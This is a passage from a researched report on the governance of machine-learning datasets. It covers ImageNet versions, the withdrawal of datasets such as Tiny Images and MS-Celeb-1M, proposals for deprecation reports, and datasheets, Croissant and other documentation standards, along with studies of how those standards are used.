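Courts also disagree on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. A Munich court found in 2026 that the music generator Suno does, because users can get the original songs back out. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that this contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

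### When the training images are secret

LAION and CommonPool have had so many audits partly because outsiders can download them. OpenAI never released CLIP's training pairs, and Google has not released the 1.8 billion pairs used to train its model ALIGN or the 6.6 billion used to train BASIC, so outsiders cannot repeat the résumé count on those collections. They depend on what a company chooses to disclose, apart from any description the law requires. Google, for example, has stated that it used LAION data for its image generator Imagen.

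Outsiders can still test the model by measuring its errors on photographs of different groups of people, as researchers have done with CLIP, but they can't tell from a biased answer which training images caused it. They can also try to make an image generator reproduce its training pictures. Hong and colleagues cite researchers who recovered almost identical copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen by entering captions from the training data. A close copy of a distinctive photograph is strong evidence that the model trained on it. If no copy appears, the model may still have trained on the photograph, because models memorise only some of their training images and the tester may not know the right caption.

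This makes it hard for people to enforce their rights. In the Gemini case, Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. A photographer can search LAION's list for a picture's web address, but has no such list for a private dataset.

LAION argues that openness is safer because anyone can inspect the data and report problems. Birhane and colleagues also welcomed the chance to see what such collections contain, but criticised LAION for ignoring the interests of the people most likely to be harmed. But publishing the links also helps others find and copy the private or illegal material behind them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs might lead companies to disclose even less, for fear of being sued.

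## What happens to old versions and withdrawn datasets

When the ImageNet team removed most person categories from full ImageNet in 2021, it could not replace the copies that laboratories had downloaded over the previous ten years. Many laboratories kept training models on the old copies.

### Versions called ImageNet

Luccioni and Crawford count nine versions of ImageNet, five by the ImageNet team and four by other researchers:

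| Version | Date | Official | Images | Contents or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 10K | 2010 | Yes | 9 million | 10,184 categories with more than 200 images each |
| ImageNet-1k | 2010 | Yes | 1.43 million | 1,000 categories for the yearly challenge, with the final list in 2012 |
| Full ImageNet, 2011 | 2011 | Yes | 14.2 million | 21,841 categories |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2015 | No | 110,000 | 200 categories for a Stanford course, with pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels |
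| ImageNetV2 | 2019 | No | 10,000 | New test images for the 1,000 categories |
| ReaL | 2020 | No | 50,000 | New labels for the validation set |
| Full ImageNet, 2021 | 2021 | Yes | 13.2 million | 19,167 categories, without most of the person categories |
| Face-blurred ImageNet-1k | 2021 | Yes | 1.43 million | Same categories, with blurred faces |
| ImageNet-21K-P | 2021 | No | About 12.4 million | 11,221 categories, without those that had fewer than 500 images |

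ReImageNet has since added a tenth. There are also many minor variants. TensorFlow Datasets, a library for loading data, offered 25 versions of ImageNet when Luccioni and Crawford looked.

The 2011 and 2021 versions of the full ImageNet collection are easy to confuse because both are called ImageNet-21K.

Full ImageNet also has no official test set, so each organisation sets aside its own images for testing. Some photographs appear in several categories, so a random split can put one copy in the training data and another, with a different label, in the test data. A model that gives the label it learned for that photograph will then be marked wrong. Luccioni and Crawford counted 12,845,700 different images in the 2011 version, so about 1.35 million of its 14.2 million entries are repeats.

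### What 65 models trained on

To find out which versions people use, Luccioni and Crawford examined PyTorch Image Models, a library of vision models that are already trained and ready to download. They identified the version of full ImageNet behind 65 models from 2019 to 2023:

| Training data | All models | Models from 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 version | 24 | 9 |
| Google's variant of the 2011 version | 32 | 4 |
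| Microsoft's variant of the 2011 version | 6 | 6 |
| ImageNet-21K-P | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 version | 1 | 1 |

Google's variant of ImageNet adds two categories, "picture" and "bleacher", and Microsoft's lists the categories in a different order. Both still include the person categories that the ImageNet team removed, so 62 of the 65 models were trained on those categories. The 2011 version is no longer on ImageNet's website, and Luccioni and Crawford ask where model makers are getting it.

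The figure of one in 65 understates adoption of the new version, because most of the models date from 2021 or earlier and many of their makers had no chance to use it. Of the 20 later models, one used it. These 20 belong to only five families, and a laboratory usually trains every size of a model on the same data, so the survey records about five decisions, one of them in favour of the new version. The survey covers a single library and, as Luccioni and Crawford acknowledge, can't show what commercial systems use.

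One of the later families is EVA-02, which came first in ReImageNet's comparison of models. Its makers used the 2011 version.

### Why old versions last

Changing the data makes it harder to compare models. Suppose a laboratory trains a new network on the 2021 version and it scores slightly lower than a rival trained on the 2011 version. The lower score could come from the network's design or from the missing million images, and nobody can tell which without retraining the rival on the 2021 version. Laboratories can avoid this problem by continuing to use the old data.

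An audit of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular sets of small pictures, found that up to 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training data. The auditors replaced the duplicates and released a corrected version, but researchers again kept using the original. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), who describe the audit in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, blame scattered hosting and poor communication. Comparability is probably at least as important, because even researchers who know about the corrected version need scores on the original to compare with earlier work.

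Old versions of ImageNet are also easy to find on sites such as Academic Torrents, where researchers share large files. Many people start from a trained model and never download the pictures. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, point out that the widely used programming tools Keras and PyTorch come with models trained on ImageNet. Removing a category from the dataset does not change models already trained on it.

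Users may not hear about a change to a dataset. In 2021, the ImageNet team announced that it had updated the full dataset, but did not ask users to delete or replace older copies. Reviewers often can't check which version a paper's authors used. Peng's team studied papers that used face and person datasets and could not work out the exact dataset in 42 of 446 cases. Of 60 papers they checked for a link to the data, only six had one.

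### Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University built 80 Million Tiny Images using WordNet nouns, as ImageNet's team did, but had nobody check the results. A program sent the nouns to search engines and saved 79.3 million pictures at 32 by 32 pixels. One of the researchers, Antonio Torralba, told The Register that they had copied 53,464 nouns directly from WordNet, though the article, *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset*, also gives a figure of about 75,000 categories. *Large image datasets*, by Prabhu and Birhane, quotes the researchers' own estimate that people appear in 23% of the pictures, or about 18 million.

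In June 2020, Prabhu and Birhane reported that the labels in 80 Million Tiny Images included racist and sexist slurs. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". The dataset's makers took it offline within days after The Register told them about the paper. Torralba, one of the makers, apologised and said they should have screened the images by hand.

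Antonio Torralba first said that 80 Million Tiny Images was offline so that his lab could remove the offending material. The dataset's creators then decided to withdraw it permanently, because people often can't recognise what a 32 by 32 pixel picture shows, and so couldn't reliably find the offensive ones. The amount of work was a lesser obstacle. At 50 images a minute, the estimated speed of ImageNet's workers, one person could look at every picture once in about 26,000 hours, a sixth of the estimated time spent on ImageNet. Prabhu and Birhane had suggested reviewing the labels that describe people, as the ImageNet team had done. That would have removed the slurs, but not the offensive pictures filed under harmless nouns.

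The makers of Tiny Images asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. More than 1,700 works had cited it by then. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain pictures selected from Tiny Images, stayed available. CIFAR-10 was labelled separately, so it did not inherit the slurs in the Tiny Images labels, but its pictures come from the same search results.

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues report that Tiny Images was still being shared and used after it was withdrawn. They don't count the papers that used it, so it is unclear whether the makers' explicit request to stop using it had any effect.

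### MS-Celeb-1M

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for face recognition research. It contained more than 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, according to the Irish Times article *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, which lists military researchers and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii among the dataset's users. Many of the supposed celebrities were fairly ordinary people, and nobody had asked for their consent.

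Microsoft removed the dataset in April 2019, after critical reports by the Financial Times and MegaPixels, a project that investigates face datasets. It made no announcement. The dataset "quietly disappeared", writes Roberts (2019) in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had taken the site down "because the research challenge is over". Less than two months later, somebody uploaded a copy to Academic Torrents. The licence prohibited such copying, but Microsoft had taken it down with the site.

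Peng and colleagues measured what happened after the removal. They also studied DukeMTMC, a collection of video from cameras on Duke University's campus, which its makers removed in the same month. A third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was still available, and they used it to follow changes over a longer period.

Many papers use a dataset indirectly, through an edited version or a model trained on it, so the researchers searched the text of papers for the names of these derivatives. They then collected every paper that cited the original or a derivative with at least 100 citations. For each of the two withdrawn datasets, they sampled about 20% of the papers, spread across publication years, and one researcher read each sampled paper to see what data it used.

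| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers found | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Of these, the original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Of these, an edited version | 17 | 72 |
| Of these, a trained model | 26 | 0 |

Scaling the sample up to all the papers found gives about 275 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC in 2020 alone. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search missed some papers and derivatives. In the blog post *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers count at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after the dataset was removed.

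Some of these researchers had probably finished their experiments before April 2019, and others may never have heard about the withdrawal. The study can't show how many papers would have used the data if it had stayed online, so the removals may have reduced use without ending it.

Deleting the original dataset achieves little because people can keep using edited versions. Nearly all of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC came from edited versions, 63 of them from DukeMTMC-ReID alone. Its makers had cropped images of individual people from the video frames to test whether programs could recognise the same person on different cameras. This version stayed online when the original disappeared.

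After MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, it stayed in use most often through models trained on it. Peng's team found 21 collections of such models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 20 of them were still available after the withdrawal. Microsoft had limited the dataset to non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 collections kept this restriction. Nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence.

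### A procedure for withdrawal

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues compared six datasets that their makers had withdrawn or partly removed, including ImageNet. Only the makers of Tiny Images had asked people to stop using the data. DukeMTMC's lead author explained in the student newspaper that the project had broken the university's ethics rules by filming outdoors and sharing the data without protections, but few users outside the university would have seen it.

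The team proposes that makers who deprecate a dataset, meaning that they officially tell people to stop using it, should publish a report with six parts. They illustrate it with FaceFeels, an invented collection of six million faces for recognising emotions:

| Part of the report | What the FaceFeels laboratory does |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Cites the lack of consent, doubts about reading emotions from faces, and possible harm |
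| Plan for removal and for limiting harm | Emails everyone who downloaded the data and asks other sites to remove their copies |
| Appeal | Accepts requests for continued use for 30 days and answers within 15 |
| Timeline | Removes the data 30 days after the announcement |
| Later access | Keeps a copy that only approved auditors can use |
| Publication check | Asks authors with permission to submit proof of it with their papers |

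The proposal would also give each dataset a permanent identifier, such as the DOI that journals give to articles. A DOI still works when a file moves or disappears, so anyone following an old reference would reach the withdrawal report. Research cited in the paper found that only about 3% of computer vision datasets had one. A large conference or professional body would keep a central record of withdrawn datasets, and conferences would have authors confirm that they had not used any.

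This procedure would have worked better for some datasets than for others. The FaceFeels laboratory can contact its users because it recorded their email addresses, but the procedure could not have reached people who downloaded MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents. Companies can also keep using private copies without publishing a paper that someone could check.

Legal risk discourages makers from explaining why they withdrew a dataset. MegaFace, a face dataset, closed after The New York Times suggested that it might violate an Illinois privacy law, but the only reasons given on its website were that the project had met its goals and that maintenance would be a burden. Luccioni and colleagues would let makers leave some legal details out of their withdrawal reports, which makes the reports easier to obtain but less informative.

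Regulators can go further than dataset makers. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Ever had to delete the models it had developed from its users' pictures, along with the photos of users who had closed their accounts. Such an order covers trained models, unlike a notice on a dataset's website, but it binds only the company concerned.

### Whether anyone follows it

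The proposal has spread mainly as advice. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends the six-part report. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that sites that host datasets give every changed file a new version number and keep withdrawal reports at the dataset's DOI. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that when makers have abandoned a benchmark, government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups issue the notice instead. In 2024, Luccioni and Crawford, who worked on the original proposal, were still urging the field to adopt clearer practices.

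Experience with scientific papers suggests that even an established system for withdrawing datasets would have a limited effect. Journals have issued formal retraction notices for decades, and papers are easier to identify than datasets. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of these, 53% were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction, and the median was one such citation. Among 24 late citations confirmed in detail, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results. This sample is too small to give a general rate, but it shows why Luccioni and colleagues want conferences to check for withdrawn data instead of relying on authors to notice.

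### The case against deletion

A successful withdrawal can also destroy evidence. Peng and colleagues quote Crawford and Paglen's complaint about "inaccessible or disappearing datasets", which researchers need to study if the data have shaped systems in everyday use. Luccioni and Crawford, for example, needed the 2011 version of ImageNet to compare it with the 2021 version, but ImageNet had stopped offering the older one. The unofficial copies that keep slurs in circulation also let researchers check what the ImageNet team removed.

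Deletion also makes earlier results harder to repeat. Someone who doubts EVA-02's reported accuracy can test the finished model, but they would have to retrain it on the same images to find out whether the design or the data produced that accuracy.

The restricted copy in the FaceFeels example only partly solves these problems. Auditors could study the photographs, but the laboratory would refuse anyone who wanted to train a face or emotion recognition system, so nobody could repeat the original training experiments. The laboratory would also choose its own auditors, so it could keep out critics. An independent holder, such as a university library, would be better placed to decide who gets access. For some material, such as the child abuse images linked from LAION-5B, even a restricted research copy would be indefensible.

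## Datasheets and other dataset documentation

A datasheet records where a dataset's data came from, what they contain and which uses suit them. Dataset makers write it while they are still building the dataset, unlike a withdrawal report, which they publish when they want people to stop using their data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet. They posted a first draft in March 2018, and a journal published the final version in 2021.

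### The analogy with electronic parts

The term "datasheet" comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers can describe all capacitors with one simple mathematical model, but real capacitors depart from it in ways that matter only in some circuits. Flaws in a dataset likewise matter only for some uses. For example, ImageNet-1k's "black-footed ferret" category contains pictures of pet ferrets. This matters little when comparing two networks across 1,000 categories, but a great deal when counting wild ferrets in photographs.

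The analogy is weaker for testing. Manufacturers test components to international standards, which nearly 20,000 experts help to write. Dataset makers have no agreed test even for the share of wrong labels, which is partly why audits of ImageNet's validation set produced estimates of that share from about 5% to 20%. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

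### Fifty-three questions

The 2020 version has 53 questions in seven groups, not counting the space for other comments at the end of each group:

| Group | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why did the makers create the dataset, and who funded it? |
| Composition | 16 | Does it contain errors, or anything that might offend? |
| Collection | 13 | How much did crowd workers earn? Did the people in the data consent? |
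| Processing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Did the makers keep the raw data? |
| Uses | 5 | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | 6 | Which licence applies? |
| Maintenance | 7 | Is there a list of known errors? Will older versions stay available? |

Gebru's team wants dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, because the questions may change their plans. Creators who first consider consent after downloading a million photographs can only record that they didn't ask for it. The researchers oppose automating the answers for the same reason.

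The researchers tested the datasheet questions on two existing datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews, and with product teams at two large US technology companies. The product teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. They also reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no. After advice from lawyers, they replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones, which dataset makers can answer without judging whether they have broken the law.

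"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that datasheets take time to write, that an honest answer can expose a company to a lawsuit or reveal its trade secrets, and that dataset makers can't foresee every use of their data.

### Data statements, nutrition labels, data cards and Croissant

Other researchers proposed rival formats at about the same time. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for text and speech datasets. These include details such as the labellers' native language, which would also have been useful for ImageNet's international workforce. The dataset nutrition label, by Sarah Holland and colleagues, is a shorter summary for engineers checking for problems while they develop a model. Google released a data card, a lightweight datasheet, with its Open Images collection. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes similar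 templates for Hugging Face and for GEM, a project on language generation.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, sorts dataset documentation by audience. She classes nutrition labels as technical reports and datasheets as plain-language documents that managers, auditors and members of the public can also read. By her account, datasheets were the only plain-language format for training data that suited every field and technique.

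All of these formats consist mainly of prose, so a program can't easily find, say, every image dataset whose makers obtained consent. Croissant is a machine-readable format that stores each answer in a named field. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 of these fields. Ten are core fields, such as name, creator and licence. The other 20 belong to Croissant's responsible-AI extension and cover topics such as how the makers collected the data, how far annotators agreed and the dataset's limitations. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three sites that host datasets, support the format. These sites can work out structural details, such as the columns in a table, from the files themselves, but a person or a program has to find the rest in the makers' description of the dataset.

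### A datasheet for ImageNet

ImageNet's makers had no such form in 2009, nine years before the first draft of the datasheet proposal. The paper by Deng and colleagues nevertheless contains many of the answers. A short datasheet based only on that paper would look like this:

| Question | Answer in the 2009 paper | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training and comparing recognition programs; research on human vision | Answered |
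| Funding | A National Science Foundation grant; Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo; fellowships for two authors | Answered |
| Contents | 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, about 400 by 350 pixels on average | Answered |
| Errors | 99.7% precision in a check of 80 categories | Answered |
| Training and test split | None recommended | Missing |
| Offensive material | – | Missing |
| Search queries | WordNet synonyms, with added words and in four further languages | Answered |
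| Search engines and dates | "Several" engines, without names or dates | Partly |
| Labellers and their pay | Mechanical Turk workers; no rate of pay | Partly |
| Voting | At least ten votes on a sample, then votes up to a confidence threshold of unstated value | Partly |
| Notice, consent and ethical review | – | Missing |
| Raw data | No word on whether the team kept the votes or rejected images | Missing |
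| Unsuitable uses | – | Missing |
| Access and licence | Free on a public website; no licence terms | Partly |
| Contact | University email addresses | Answered |
| Maintenance | Plans for growth and for expert labels in difficult categories; no list of errors or policy on old versions | Partly |

The paper gives the most detail about the parts of the process that the researchers designed themselves. It covers much less about the workers, the people in the photographs and what would happen to the dataset later. These omissions don't suggest secrecy, since conference papers are short and some of the missing facts came out afterwards. For example, Dulhanty and Wong's audit lists the search engines, and Li gave the number of workers in her talks.

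### Which troubles a datasheet would have exposed

Documenting the voting process would have had the most immediate practical benefit. A datasheet with the voting thresholds and a link to the raw votes would have given Recht's team a target to match when they rebuilt the validation set, though they would still have needed workers similar to the original ones.

The composition questions also cover whether a dataset represents the larger set it comes from, such as in its geographic coverage. Deng's team had not checked this, so they could only have answered truthfully that they didn't know. Users would then have learned of a possible skew eight years before anyone measured it, but not how large it was.

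The questions about pay and consent need only short factual answers. A truthful datasheet for ImageNet would have given a rate per image and stated that nobody had asked the people in the photographs for consent. However, a loophole in the form lets makers skip eight questions, including those on consent and on whether anyone could identify individuals, if they answer no to whether their dataset "relates to people". The 2009 version of ImageNet covered twelve branches of WordNet, such as birds, tools and furniture, and none of them was "person". Deng's team could have answered no in good faith, even though people appear by chance in pictures of animals and objects.

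A datasheet might not have exposed the offensive person categories. The team had filtered out synsets with warning words in their definitions, so it could truthfully have reported taking precautions. A careful reader might have spotted the weakness of this method, but someone would still have had to go through all the names, as the graduate students later did. The team would also have needed to update the datasheet when it added people to the collection, as Gebru and colleagues recommend for every new version.

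A datasheet would have helped least with wrong labels. Under "errors", the ImageNet team would have entered the 99.7% label accuracy it had measured and had no reason to doubt. Only wildlife experts and later audits found the mislabelled animals and overlapping categories. A datasheet can't replace an audit, because dataset makers can report only what they already know or look up to answer its questions.

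The maintenance questions might have helped with the confusion over versions. One is how the makers will tell users that a version is obsolete. To answer it, ImageNet's team would have had to plan for this long before replacing the full dataset in 2021.

### How much documentation exists

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), the largest study of dataset documentation, covers all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. (This is Xinyu Yang, not Kaiyu Yang of the ImageNet team.) Hugging Face provides a template with five main sections for documenting a dataset in a "dataset card". Only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with anything in it, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

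Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86.0% of the cards had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, but makers of popular datasets also tend to have more time and get more questions from users. The study can't separate these explanations.

The cards contain little about risks. In the top 100, descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70% of the text, while the section on social impact, biases and other limitations took up 2.1%. Makers often left that section out, though those who included it wrote about 98 words on average.

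Arda and colleagues found more information in research papers. They had a language model fill in the 30 Croissant fields for 602 papers about datasets, and people checked 102 of the results. On average, the papers contained information for 19.2 fields, or 64%. More than 90% covered limitations and possible uses, but fewer than a quarter gave the dates of data collection. These papers mostly describe heavily downloaded datasets, so 64% is probably too high for datasets in general. A field also counts as documented even if the paper gives little information for it, which helps explain why nearly every paper covers limitations while the cards give them so little space.

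Users of finished models learn even less about the data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined about 98,000 automatically generated lists of the components that went into models. Only 39% named any dataset. The share was 65% for models that cited a paper and 35% for the rest.

Good documentation can hide problems if it only describes a collection as a whole. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, which covers four countries and has exemplary documentation. In the Kenyan part, the annotators' agreement was only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ImageNet's average of 99.7% can hide a bad category in the same way.

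*VIDS* (2026) proposes a standard for medical images that includes a record of who made each annotation, when and with what tool. Four well-known medical datasets averaged 8% on this part of the standard. One of them, the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, has a datasheet but no such record for individual labels. The scores are low partly because the standard didn't exist when these datasets were made.

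Conferences have begun to require documentation. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required Croissant files with the responsible-AI fields for all dataset submissions in 2026. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16% of authors in its dataset section reported difficulties with submission, mostly with hosting their data or producing the Croissant file. Reviewers still have to judge the quality of the answers in the file.

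### Whether engineers act on a datasheet

Karen Boyd tested datasheets in an experiment with 23 machine learning engineers. She gave them a set of 171 face photographs and a fictional assignment from a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted a program to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Boyd had deliberately chosen photographs mostly of white people (89%) and men (71%). Eleven engineers, selected at random, also received a datasheet that disclosed this imbalance and stated that the people shown might not have agreed to the use of their pictures.

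The engineers spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud while they planned the work. Boyd didn't mention ethics until the end of the interview that followed.

| | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 11 | 12 |
| Raised an ethical issue while working | 7 | 4 |
| Raised one only in the interview | 3 | 8 |
| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never raised an issue had not opened the datasheet. Of the seven who raised one while working, four had the datasheet on their screens at the time. One of the other three had called face detection "fun and scary" in the first minute. This engineer joked about most of the datasheet's answers, but said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reaching the question about the dataset's impact on the people in it.

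The result is encouraging but weak. If datasheets had no effect, a difference at least this large in their favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which probably made engineers in both groups more alert to racial bias. Boyd measured what participants noticed, and the sessions were too short to show whether they would have refused the job or collected better data. Her datasheet was also unusually frank. A vague one might do harm, since one participant took a datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had already discussed the ethical concerns.

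*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes a study in which researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer datasheet questions. The researchers found existing documentation "ad hoc and myopic". Participants struggled to imagine what someone unfamiliar with their dataset would need to know, and did not connect the questions with ethical problems. This casts doubt on the hope that writing a datasheet leads dataset makers to reflect on their choices.

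### Cards written by machines

Many practitioners would like software to write the documentation, and language models can now produce a plausible card from a research paper. Arda's team compared 24 systems for filling in Croissant fields. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. Systems that used the same model but split the work into several steps scored 0.566 to 0.652. They left blank 11% to 15% of the responsible-AI fields that could be filled in from the paper, compared with 2.4% for the single pass. Models released since then may score higher.

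When annotators checked an older model's drafts, they rated 83.4% of the entries fully correct. Of the ratings that found a fault, 43.0% were for incomplete answers, 19.5% for information in the wrong field and 9.7% for invented answers, which therefore made up only about 1.6% of all ratings. The true rate of invented answers may be higher, because the annotators saw the model's answer before they looked for their own.

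In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could write cards for 2,541 models and datasets from the papers alone. They found a trade-off between how complete the cards were and how faithful they were to the papers.

Some programs are designed to fill gaps in dataset cards. The one described in *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) first searches the dataset's paper for each answer and, if it finds none, writes one based on the cards of similar datasets. Language models acting as judges preferred its cards to ones written by people. But if such a program were run on the 2009 ImageNet paper, it might find no rate of pay and fill in a typical rate from another crowdsourced image collection. The card would look more complete than the datasheet above, and readers would not know that ImageNet's makers had not reported the rate. The same study found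 that datasets with crowdsourced labels tend to have less complete cards, so these programs would have more gaps to fill in this way.

Appel (2025) reviews the literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and concludes that automated documentation often contains errors but is better than none. This is reasonable for a program that copies facts from a paper and leaves the other fields empty. It is much less convincing for a program that fills those fields with facts from other datasets, because users who see a blank field at least know to ask.

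### Disclosure laws and a draft standard

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act now makes some documentation compulsory. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission's template covers the main types of source, such as public datasets, licensed material and web pages, and includes a list of the most heavily used web domains. It does not require a list of individual works, so a photographer could learn that a company had used a particular photo site without being able to tell whether their own pictures were included.

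California's law AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the types of label, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces developers to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

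Both laws apply to the companies behind certain AI models, not to researchers who publish a dataset, so neither would have required a datasheet for ImageNet. They matter more for private collections such as the one used to train CLIP.

In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an outline of a standard for documenting datasets and models. The outline is a "zero draft", an early text that NIST prepares with outside experts and passes on to the organisations that write formal standards. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) compared the draft with existing practice on Hugging Face, where about a third of the 2.3 million models had no documentation file. In two small samples, models whose files shared more words with the draft tended to have more downloads, but the correlation was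 weak (about 0.3), and there was none among the most popular models.

These comparisons are rough. The study's word counts list "number" and "available" among the words that never occur in nearly 1.6 million files, which can't be right. Shared vocabulary is also a poor measure of quality, because someone can use all the draft's terms without giving a useful answer.

### Forms filled in without care

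Critics of datasheets doubt that people will fill them in properly, since dataset makers do the work and other people get most of the benefit. Appel says effort is an important reason few practitioners use the existing standards. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, cite earlier research that found no clear organisational incentive to write such documents. They looked for good examples and analysed ten datasheets and ten model cards, the equivalent documents for models. Even these varied widely in detail. One datasheet's entry on whether there was a list of errors was "Not at present, but we will create one as necessary".

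Word counts from Hugging Face are cruder evidence. Bajcsy and Keyrouz list "information", "needed" and "optional" among the 20 most frequent words in the site's model documentation. Its template has "More Information Needed" wherever an author hasn't written anything yet, and many authors have evidently left it there.

Defenders can reply that such a phrase is useful. Readers of an ordinary paper may not notice that it never mentions pay or consent. A form with set questions makes the gap easy to see, and anyone can count the gaps across thousands of datasets, as Arda's team did.

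Readers can spot missing information only if everyone uses the same list of questions. Gebru and colleagues let dataset makers skip questions that don't apply, so a missing answer on consent could mean that the dataset contains no people or that the makers preferred not to discuss it. Croissant's fixed fields avoid this problem, but a meaningless phrase in a field still counts as an answer. Gaps are easiest to spot in plain facts such as dates, licences and rates of pay. They are harder to spot in answers to an open question about biases, because "some biases may be present" is always true.

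Visible gaps in a datasheet also change little unless somebody acts on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations keep any training dataset without a datasheet out of their internal registries. A rule like this, or NeurIPS's requirement, gives makers a reason to write something. To get careful answers, a registry or conference would have to send back forms with the pay or consent section left blank. The makers of a dataset like ImageNet would then have had to look up the pay figure or state that they had never asked for consent.
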